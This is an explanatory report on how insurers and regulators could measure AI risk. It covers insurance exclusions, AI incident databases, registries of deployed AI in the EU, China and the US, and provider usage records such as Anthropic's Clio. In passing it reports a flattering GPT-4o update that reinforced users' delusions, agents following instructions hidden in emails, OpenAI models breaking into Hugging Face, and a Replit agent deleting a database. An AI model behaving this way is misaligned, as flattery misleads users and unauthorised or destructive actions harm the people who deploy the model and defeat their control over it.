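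Knowing the model's name is also not quite enough. Trout and colleagues say that most developers keep a backup from another provider, which would reduce the losses if a model went offline. A backup is less useful when a model keeps running but behaves badly. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because the model had become so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions. A backup that takes over only when the main model stops responding would not have prevented this.

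Cyber insurers have already had to deal with failures that reached thousands of companies in a day, such as NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage. These are strong evidence against CSIS's argument that cyber losses stay within the computer systems of individual organisations, while losses from a shared AI model have no such limit. AI may well make the problem worse, because businesses use the same model for many different tasks.

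### Early AI catastrophe scenarios

Companies that sell cyber catastrophe models to insurers have begun to work on AI. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* sorts possible AI events into six families, including harmful output, physical damage, attacks on AI systems and supplier failure, and considers which kinds of insurance each could affect. An insurer can use this as a checklist for its own policies, but sorting events is only a first step towards estimating their cost.

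To get a cost, a modeller has to assume things that nobody has measured. Suppose 20,000 insured businesses might use a certain model, 40 percent of them do, 25 percent of those lose money when it fails, and each loses $500,000. The total is

20,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 × $500,000 = $1 billion.

The total would be $3 billion if the two percentages were 60 and 50, and $200 million if they were 20 and 10. Without better data, any of these totals is plausible. Insurers could find the first percentage by asking their clients. The second is harder to find because it depends on how closely people check the model's work and how long the failure goes unnoticed. Even a good estimate of the total would not show how likely the event was.

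Nuclear insurance suggests that such guesses can be roughly accurate. By the 1970s insurers had very little accident data, but they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. Trout and colleagues report that a later study found this was roughly right, while a government estimate from the same period, one per 20,000 years, was far too low. But the insurers' engineers could visit every reactor, and CSIS notes that there were only about a hundred in the US. AI insurers have many more sites to inspect and do not yet have a list of them.

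The lack of data also keeps other investors away. Insurers pass some hurricane risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined event happens. *The Insurability Frontier* explains that nobody has agreed on a suitable event for AI. An outage, for instance, is easy to observe but may have little to do with how much insurers lose.

### Whether exclusion is prudence or withdrawal

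The case for excluding AI is strongest for old policies that were priced without considering it. An insurer that keeps paying for a growing risk without charging for it could become insolvent, which would also hurt its other clients. Trout and colleagues call exclusions a "healthy market correction" for this reason. Policies written for employees and ordinary software may also have unsuitable terms for AI agents, which can follow instructions hidden in an email or give thousands of clients the same wrong answer.

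Exclusion can also create a market for separate cover, because businesses that know they are uninsured have a reason to buy it. Cyber insurance developed roughly this way. CSIS reports that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber.

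Trout and colleagues are less confident that this will happen without help. They warn that insurers who exclude a risk also leave that market, with no clear path back. CSIS makes the same complaint and points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research, promotes independent checks of AI systems, and CSIS's recommendations include such checks and a federal incident database. The 20-year figure is a matter of record, however. Trout and colleagues also cite estimates that insurance still covers at most about a tenth of cyber losses.

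The choice also affects how much insurers can learn:

| How the policy treats AI | Does the insurer hear about the loss? | Does it record AI as the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Usually, if the client expects payment | Only if claims staff ask |
| Excluded | Less often, because the client expects nothing | Perhaps, when it rejects a claim |
| Expressly covered | Usually | Usually, because payment depends on it |

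Critics are therefore right that exclusion stops data from accumulating, but silent cover may not have produced much either, because an insurer that pays for an AI agent's mistake may file the claim under professional negligence. Keeping silent cover for another ten years would protect some clients, but it would not by itself show how often agents fail.

Covering AI losses explicitly, but with a low limit, is a reasonable compromise. Jia and colleagues recommend that insurers start small and learn from experience, and some insurers already add AI to existing policies with a separate, lower limit. In the example of 1,000 clients, a limit of $20,000 each for failures of a shared model would cap the insurer's loss at $20 million instead of $1 billion. Clients would still have a reason to report the failure, and the insurer would learn how many clients it affected.

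The insurer would have to ask each client how much it lost in total, because the payments would show only the first $20,000. A large company might also decide that $20,000 was not worth the trouble of explaining what its agent had done.

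## Public AI incident databases: what their counts can and cannot show

Insurers can recognise few claims as AI losses. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses put AI second in the insurer Allianz's ranking of their biggest risks, but AI is not among the top 20 categories in claims data. Allianz says this is because claims staff file most AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability.

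Public databases of AI incidents include an event only if someone thinks AI was involved. Insurers and researchers have begun to use these databases as a substitute for loss data. But nearly all the entries come from the news, and news coverage is a poor guide to how often something happens.

### How a news report becomes an entry

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which depends on volunteers. Its editors' guide, quoted by Mengesha and colleagues, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can list an incident without first establishing the facts. By mid-2026 the database listed 1,460 incidents. Its entry numbers had reached 1697 by September, but they do not show how many incidents it lists.

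Volunteers sent in 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which become entries. Just 123 named people sent 84 percent of the submissions. Most of these people pass on articles they come across, so the record depends heavily on what they read.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost fully automated. A news-monitoring platform groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads directly or indirectly to one of a list of harms. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In mid-2026 AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

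Charlie Pownall started AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) in 2019. It relies on public reports and human editors, and also covers public disputes and automated systems that other collections might not call AI. Such differences in scope are not surprising, because most jurisdictions have no standard way of classifying AI incidents, as Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*.

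MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. A language-model program built by the company Arcola AI reads the reports and grades each incident for 13 types of harm, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the program agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, "negligible" also covers incidents for which nobody reported that type of harm, so a serious harm can be graded "negligible" because news articles left it out.

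Mengesha and colleagues tested a language model on a similar task, deciding which AIID entries matched a particular question. On chatbot incidents, the model's agreement with human raters was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.68. This shows that people reading the same entry often disagree about what it describes. It is not strong evidence that the model is better, because there were only four raters.

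### One incident, and the facts its entry usually lacks

*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* lists Incident 1697, which began with a report that a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, had pleaded guilty to contacting his mistress thousands of times and illegally searching police databases to track romantic rivals, an ex-girlfriend and his wife. The report's headline doesn't mention AI, so somebody had to recognise that one of the tools, Flock Safety's licence-plate reader system, might count as AI, and an editor had to agree. The entry's title names the product and adds the word "reportedly". Entries in the database also have fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed, and MIT's program uses the reports attached to each entry to grade the harm.

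Nothing in the title suggests that the cameras malfunctioned. An actuary pricing insurance against faulty AI would probably leave this incident out, while one pricing liability cover for police departments would want it. Either would also need facts that news reports seldom contain:

| Fact | Why an insurer needs it | What a public entry usually offers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | To find other clients with the same defect | At best, the name of a product |
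| Deployer | To work out whose policy might pay | An alleged name, if a reporter gave one |
| Cost | To estimate severity | A grade, or a sum that a court or company disclosed |
| Number of people exposed | To calculate a rate | Almost always nothing |

Even specialist collections have these gaps. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, listed 289 attacks by November 17, 2026, but named the model in only 119. AIM's search form lets users filter by industry, type of harm and how autonomous the system was, but not by any of the four facts in the table.

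### Why press-based counts mislead

An incident must meet six conditions to enter a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI as a cause and record what happened. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must collect the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

The effect of these hurdles multiplies. Suppose one type of harm has an 80 percent chance of clearing each hurdle and another has a 50 percent chance. The shares that reach the database are

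0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent and 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 percent.

If the two harms were equally common, the first would appear in a database about 17 times as often as the second. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in English easily clears the hurdles to being recorded, but a credit-scoring program that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never clear any of them.

Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days, which offers a rare chance to check news coverage against compulsory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The state received up to 22 reports in a month, while the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the monthly counts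 was only 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20, which could still be due to chance. The two sources were not counting quite the same thing, since the AIID's cases appear to include some from other states and some Teslas with a human supervising. Even so, the AIID's counts were a poor guide to California's collisions.

Language also affects which incidents are counted. AIM's language menu offers only Arabic, English, French and German, so a harm that newspapers cover only in Hindi or Japanese will probably be missing from AIM. Some AIID contributors use Google Translate to find foreign cases, but AIID's coverage still leans towards English.

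Duplicates can badly distort a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, they found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. AIM processes news in four-day windows, so it may treat a death and the lawsuit that follows months later as separate events.

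The AIID has nearly the opposite problem, because some of its entries cover many cases. The same search found 12 matching AIID entries for 2025, which the language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these instances came from two entries about general patterns. The rise from 2024 was sixfold when counting entries and at least five-thousandfold when counting instances.

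Many harms never become news. Research cited by Mengesha and colleagues, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggests that only 4.8 percent of American victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Sometimes even the company whose model was involved doesn't know about an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers checked their own records and found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

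The OECD tries to put its counts in proportion by noting that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This corrects for growth in AI news coverage, but not for growing use of AI. If AI companies made twice as many product announcements next year, the share would fall even if nobody were safer.

### The 2026 method for comparing harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues developed their method to separate changes in harm from changes in use. They compare harm per use in two periods to see whether it rose or fell. They used this method for their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm.

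An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage happen per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, preferably by measuring them directly. If direct measurements don't exist, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst reports that no estimate could be made. Incident databases normally give only a lower bound on harm.

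Finally, the analyst compares the trends, which gives four possible results:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Self-driving cars have the best data of any case they tried, because companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
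| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 |

The number of crashes rose by a factor of 1.90 and the miles by a factor of 3.28, so the crash rate changed by a factor of

1.90 ÷ 3.28 ≈ 0.58.

That is a fall of about 42 percent, and the result is "mitigating".

The mileage is the weak part of the calculation because nobody publishes a total for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of its share of all autonomous miles (49 percent) and its share of crash reports (68 percent). Either share alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both below 9.4, so the direction of the result does not depend on this choice.

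To express the remaining doubt, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 1.5 on 187 million miles means the analyst is 95 percent confident that the true figure is between 125 million and 281 million. A program draws thousands of possible values from these ranges and checks which of the four results each draw gives. If use or harm per use changes by less than about 5 percent, the program counts the draw as unclassifiable. With factors of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles, 91 percent of draws were mitigating, 2 percent escalating and 7 percent unclassifiable.

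The program lowers these percentages when the draws disagree about the direction, so they are not simply shares of the draws. In the chatbot case, the published inputs imply that harm per conversation fell in about 82 percent of draws and rose in about 14 percent. The program subtracts the 14 from the 82 and divides the resulting 68 percent between mitigating, which gets 58.6 percent, and escalating, which gets 9.8 percent. It labels the other 31.6 percent unclassifiable. Readers who treat the 58.6 percent as an ordinary probability will therefore underestimate how strongly the inputs point to a falling rate.

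The inputs are partly guesswork because the method has no formal rule for choosing the uncertainty factors. Using a factor of 2 instead of 1.5 for the self-driving mileage would reduce the 91 percent to about 62 percent.

The method could not classify three other cases: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams using deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI). In the cyberattack figures compiled by the telecoms company Verizon, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, which could explain the fall.

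Deliberate attacks are especially hard to turn into a rate because attackers do not report their failures. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, about 4,400 of which mentioned AI, but nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake advertisement and ignored it.

### Treating incidents like a disease

Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health agencies, which often have to act on incomplete case counts. They divide the history of a type of incident into six phases. At first there are no known cases. Incidents are then rare, increase rapidly, and stay at a high level. If controls work, incidents become less frequent and severe, and eventually rare again. Each phase calls for a different response, from watching for early signs to audits and compulsory reporting.

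They first tried to identify the phases automatically. Their program corrects for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days for self-driving incidents, and then, where the data allow, for the amount of use and public attention. When they classified California's self-driving record from the AIID and again from the state's collision reports, the two classifications matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

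They conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the program's output as one piece of evidence. To show that this could work, they read the AIID's self-driving reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival as a competitor in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. This is a sensible way to use the entries, but it is a weak test because they already knew the industry's history and did not ask an independent panel to try it.

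Deepfakes have no measure of exposure equivalent to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents and estimated exposure from the stars that users gave eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Incidents relative to this measure rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge in the raw count, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data. However, stars reflect how many people liked a tool rather than how many fake videos they made with it.

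The choice of phase also depended on judgement. Their six-phase rules put deepfakes since 2022 in the phase where controls are working. They overrode the rules and called the problem uncontrolled, because nobody had shown that any measure had produced a lasting reduction. They may well be right, but a regulator would respond very differently to the two labels.

Such labels can spread quickly. Early in 2026 the AIID's blog declared deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* described the informal post as a study. Abraham and colleagues, who include the AIID's Sean McGregor, cite this episode as a reason to make such declarations more carefully.

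### What insurers have drawn from public incidents

The insurance data company Verisk estimates that about 77 percent of the AI incidents reported in 2025 may have had some effect on insurance. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) gives the figure without explaining how Verisk reached it. The estimate is some evidence that most incidents that make the news resemble something an insurer might cover, but it does not show how many led to claims or what share of the cost insurers would pay.

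Businesses that merely deploy AI hardly appear yet in the 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits studied in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). This could mean that ordinary deployers have few losses, or equally that they settle quietly with customers while deepfakes of celebrities make headlines. An insurer that assumed the first explanation might charge deployers too little.

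Counts of AI lawsuits can differ widely, even though courts keep records. An industry report described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* found more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times as many as the study that counted 249. Copyright cases made up only 11.2 percent, slightly less than patent cases. The totals probably differ because the researchers chose different periods and definitions of an AI lawsuit.

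Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025) reports that generative AI lawsuits rose 81 percent in early 2025 compared with a year before, and that the median award in settled AI cases was $4 million. Both figures come from Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits. The median leaves out dismissed and ongoing lawsuits, so it is not the expected cost of being sued.

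Insurers' claims files avoid some of these problems. The cyber insurer Coalition says its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) draws on claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders. Coalition knows how many of its clients had no claim, so it can calculate a claim rate, which nobody can do from news reports alone. But its files cover only its own clients and the losses they claim on cyber policies. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, calls the AI losses that insurers have confirmed "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", according to Hinton. Allianz has an interest in selling cover, but the way insurers label claims makes his view plausible.

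### Whether the databases are good enough to use

Critics say that insurers cannot set prices using public databases. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) names the lack of reliable incident data as one reason insurers hesitate to cover large AI losses. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to supply the missing figures on frequency and severity by building a database modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. But a government database would have the same weakness as the existing ones unless it also recorded costs and somebody measured how much people used the AI systems.

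The people who maintain the databases accept most of this criticism. McGregor co-wrote both 2026 papers on incident trends, and Abraham and colleagues state that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on use and reporting rates. MIT tells users to treat the patterns in its tracker as indicative.

The case for public incident databases is that they help identify kinds of failure. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen, even without a denominator for calculating how often it does. Reuters mentions cases from one database in which an industrial robot fatally injured a worker after mistaking him for an object, and a deepfake tricked an executive into transferring millions. An underwriter who reads about the deepfake can start asking clients whether they call a known number before making a large payment. That question is worth asking regardless of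 whether such frauds happen ten times a year or ten thousand.

Mengesha and colleagues also argue that so much harm goes unreported that a database's count is a reasonable minimum even if it includes some duplicates. This is fair for harmful chatbot conversations, which they estimate in the millions. The argument is much less safe for individual cases of suicide and self-harm, since their 77 AIM entries for 2025 included only three such cases.

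The databases also under-record slow failures such as model drift, because these rarely become news. An underwriter should therefore ask about such failures even when the databases contain hardly any.

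## Registries of deployed AI systems

Incident databases record harm that someone has noticed, so they omit every system that has not yet caused any. A registry is a maintained list of AI systems in use that gives each system's provider, deployer and purpose. It is AI's closest equivalent to a fire insurer's map. The European Union (EU) is preparing a registry of high-risk systems, China already requires companies to file algorithms and generative AI services, and US federal agencies publish lists of how they use AI.

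Suppose someone discovers that one version of a widely used model marks down job applicants who have taken sick leave. Regulators and insurers would want to know which products contain that version and which employers use those products. They could not find this out from any of the three registries, although each has part of the answer.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires registration mainly for systems used for certain tasks in eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* (2026), an official copy of the registration rules, the provider must register such a system before putting it on the market or into service. Public bodies must also register their use of the system before they start using it.

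Private deployers do not have to register, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm. If a bank screens job applicants with a registered system, the database will show the system and its provider but not the bank. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows other deployers to register voluntarily, but they have little reason to.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* (2026) lists the information required for each registry entry. A provider enters its contact details, the system's trade name and any other reference that makes the system traceable. It also describes the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic, and states where in the EU the system is available and whether it is still on the market. A public deployer adds its own name, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of its rights and privacy impact assessments. Both must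 keep their entries up to date. Under the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026), most of this information will be public and machine-readable.

There is no field for the underlying model or its version. A provider might name the model when it describes how the system works, but it does not have to. After the discovery about sick leave, a regulator could find every registered hiring system, but it would have to ask each provider which model version the system used and which private employers had bought it.

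Providers of high-risk systems should be able to identify the model they use. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require them to have a written agreement with the company that supplies it. The EU could therefore have added a model field to its registry with little extra work for providers.

### How the 2026 amendments changed registration

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its main high-risk rules. The date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in the eight sensitive areas, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

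It is less clear when providers must start registering. The amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in the fifth. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, points out that companies might therefore have had to register by August 2, 2026. But the test for which systems are high-risk is in the first section, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to register yet. Providers also cannot register yet, because the Commission is expected to open the database only in the second half of 2027.

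The European Commission has a prototype database online. Its *High-risk AI systems* lists 23 systems that look like test data, and one provider is called "High Risk Test CY". Its *Deployments* lists 22 test deployments, at least six of them of an apparently fictional product called VisionAI 3000. If the finished database works the same way, a regulator that knows a product's name will be able to find the public bodies using it.

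Many older systems may never appear in the registry. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could buy a hiring program in 2026 and use it largely unchanged for ten years without anyone having to register it.

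The amendments also changed the rules for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk even though they work in a sensitive area. The original Act required providers to register these systems too, and the Commission proposed dropping the requirement. The IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create a loophole. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, Parliament and the Council restored the requirement but reduced the information providers must submit.

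The final text removed the field for a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and the field listing the EU countries where it was available. The public will still see which exception a provider claims, but not why the provider thinks it applies. Providers must still write the full assessment and give it to national authorities on request, so the amendment saves them little more than the work of summarising it. Without the list of countries, an authority may not know that a system is in use on its territory, and so may not know to ask for the assessment.

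### China's filings

China's registry grew out of its control of online content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, explains that since March 2022 companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules from January 2023 extended this requirement to services that generate text, sound or images, and to the companies that supply their technology. These rules probably don't cover a program that a factory uses only to schedule repairs.

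The 2022 rules give a company ten working days after launch to file its name, the service's type and field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The company must report changes within ten working days. If it ends the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

Providers of generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must also go through their local internet regulator. A company with its own model completes a national filing, while one whose application only calls a model already on file can register locally. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and local regulators had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Two later announcements, both reported by Digital Policy Alert, added 120 services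 and 95 applications by the end of April 2026, bringing the totals to 868 and 530 if no company has withdrawn any.

The local registrations come closest to what a regulator would need after finding a defect. Before registering an application this way, the local regulator has to confirm that the application calls a model already on file. Its records should therefore link the application to the model, although they may not show which version the application was calling on a given day.

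Registry entries would not lead a regulator to most of a model's users. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city had registered 147 applications, while its leading AI companies had served more than 30,000 institutions. The registry may still be complete, because an institution that buys a service does not offer it to the public. But to warn these institutions, a regulator would have to get their names from the AI companies.

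### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Each agency posts a machine-readable file of the uses it can release (White House Office of Management and Budget, *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*). The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting only about half of these, 1,818 (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

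Every entry belongs to an agency, so the deployer is always known. The models are harder to trace because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) doesn't require agencies to list every use of commercial off-the-shelf AI, which OMB considered impracticable. Agencies only certify in a consolidated report that such uses exist. A regulator would most expect to find one model serving many agencies among these off-the-shelf products, so a list of the uses affected by a problem in one model would be incomplete even if every individual entry named its model. The Defense Department is also exempt from this reporting.

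Agencies were late with the AI inventory in 2025, partly because of a government shutdown. The original deadline for publication was December 2, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. OMB's final guidance moved the reporting deadline to December 22. The EPA first published its list on February 10, 2026, and revised it in April and May, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). OMB released the combined inventory on April 14.

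Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counted 21 reporting agencies in 2023, none of them small, and 41 in 2025, still fewer than OMB's 56. Agencies that report may still leave uses out. NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, an increase of about 2,260 percent according to FedScoop, which implies only 18 the year before. NASA probably did not start some 400 uses in one year, so its earlier list was probably missing many. FedScoop also found that agencies varied widely in how they disclosed "high-impact" uses, which must meet minimum risk management standards.

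For the defective hiring model, the registries would offer the following:

| What a regulator needs | EU database | Chinese filings | US inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | No field | Should be known for locally registered applications | Not for off-the-shelf products |
| Model version | No field | Not among the items in the 2022 rules | Not for off-the-shelf products |
| Deployer | Public bodies only | The company offering the service, but not its business customers | The agency |
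| Entries so far | None, because the database has not opened | 868 services and 530 applications | 3,611 uses |

### Objections to registration

Registration takes time, which matters most to small companies. The EU avoids this problem for private deployers by exempting them all, including multinational banks. A size threshold would exempt small companies but still cover large ones. Asking providers for a list of their business customers might take even less work, since providers normally know whom they bill. Florida similarly collects its hurricane data from insurers instead of homeowners. Customer lists would work less well for products sold through resellers.

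OMB's exception for off-the-shelf products is also meant to save work, but it removes the entries that would be most useful after someone finds a defect in a shared model. Agencies could avoid most of the work by filing one line per product that names the model inside it, instead of describing every use.

Critics can also object that entries will be out of date by the time anyone needs them, which is a serious problem for a yearly list. Almost four months passed between OMB's December deadline and the release of the combined inventory. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within about a week, so an annual inventory could easily have missed it. The update also kept the name GPT-4o, so a list of model names would not have distinguished the faulty version from the previous one.

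Automatic updates would help with this, because a provider's software could send the registry a new version number whenever the model changed, without anyone filling in a form. The EU has so far planned for manual entry, and under the prototype's instructions, providers complete an online form for each system. Automatic reporting would also depend on model companies giving each version its own number and telling the businesses that rent the model when it changes.

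The security objection is strongest for the fields a regulator would need most, such as which organisations run which model version. After a defect becomes public, that list would also show attackers where to try it. The EU keeps entries for policing, migration and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, go into national registers, so a regulator would have to search up to 27 of them.

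The US has been more open. Brookings counted 86 uses supporting law enforcement in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory and 170 in the Justice Department's. Disclosing that an agency uses AI to sort evidence probably does little harm if the entry leaves out the exact model and version.

Confidential fields are a reasonable solution because they would let a regulator hold more detail than it publishes. Entries in the restricted section of the EU's database instead contain fewer fields than public ones, omitting, for example, the description of how the system works. If a regulator confidentially recorded which model each system uses, it could search those records after a defect and warn deployers privately. It could also publish the number of registered systems that depend on each model, which would help insurers estimate their accumulated exposure to that model without naming any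 business.

### What registries cannot see

The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* will be much narrower than the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" that the Commission promises on the prototype's welcome page. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that about 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its questions-and-answers page. A coding agent like the one that deleted a database at Replit would probably be among them, since writing software is not one of the eight sensitive areas.

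Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to trace because the developer has no list of customers. A company that builds a hiring product on one will have to register the product in the EU, but if it also uses the model to sort its own invoices, the registry will not list that use and the developer will not know about it.

Employers also do not always know which AI systems their staff use. An official who pastes a case file into a personal chatbot account creates a dependence on that model, but the agency cannot report this use if it does not know about it. A registry does not show how much people use the systems it lists or which individual agents are running at a given moment.

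## Usage records kept by AI companies: how much AI is used and for what

Usage telemetry is the data an AI provider collects automatically about how much people use its system, what kind of users they are and what they use it for. A registry can show that a hospital uses a certain chatbot, but not whether its staff ask it ten questions a day or ten thousand. The chatbot's provider usually knows, because its computers handle every request. Providers publish only a small part of their telemetry, and most of what they publish leaves out their business customers.

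### What a provider can count

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, report that 700 million people were sending the chatbot 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. A provider can also count several other things, and the best choice of denominator depends on the harm:

| What the provider counts | Harm it suits | Weakness |
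|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Harm to users' health | One person can have several accounts |
| Conversations or sessions | Bad advice | One may last a minute and another a month |
| Tokens, the pieces of words a model reads and writes | Errors in long documents | A long answer is not necessarily a risky one |
| Tool calls, an agent's requests to other programs | Wrong payments, deleted files | Reading a file counts the same as deleting one |
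| Hours of unattended work | Mistakes that nobody is there to stop | Includes time spent waiting |
| Refusals and flagged conversations | Attempted misuse | Changes when the provider adjusts its filters |

The choice of usage unit matters most for agents. Someone who gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to work for six hours has sent one message, but the agent may have made 2,000 tool calls. If many people switched from chatting to using agents, incidents per message could rise steeply even while incidents per tool call fell.

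### How Clio groups conversations

It is harder to find out what people use AI for than how much they use it, because that information is in the text of their conversations. Employees could not read millions of conversations, and few users would want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that uses the company's own model, Claude, to read them.

Suppose a user asks for help with a letter resigning from a named clinic in a small town. Claude first answers set questions about the conversation, leaving out private details. Asked what the user wants, it might answer "write a resignation letter". A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to answers with similar meanings, and groups the answers whose numbers are close. Claude then reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title, perhaps "draft letters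 to employers", and a description. It also arranges the groups, which may number in the thousands, under broader headings. Analysts browse the groups on a map or in a tree of headings, without seeing the conversations.

Clio protects privacy at four points. It tells Claude to omit private details from both the first answers and the group descriptions. It discards any group with too few separate accounts or conversations. Claude also checks the finished descriptions and removes groups that still contain private information. In this check, a description scores from 1 if it identifies an individual to 5 if it identifies nobody. A score of 3 is enough to pass, and means the description might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

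In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 percent of the original texts contained private information. The share fell to about 1.5 percent after the first step, and none of the final descriptions scored 3 or below. The scores came from a model that had judged 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94 percent under the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84 percent on a second set about harmful subjects, partly because some of the categories overlapped. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, but people who checked 200 real conversations found that Claude had summarised 96 percent of them accurately. Running Clio costs an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

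Clio's main weakness for incident work is that it finds only patterns shared by many conversations, so it would miss a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines this way.

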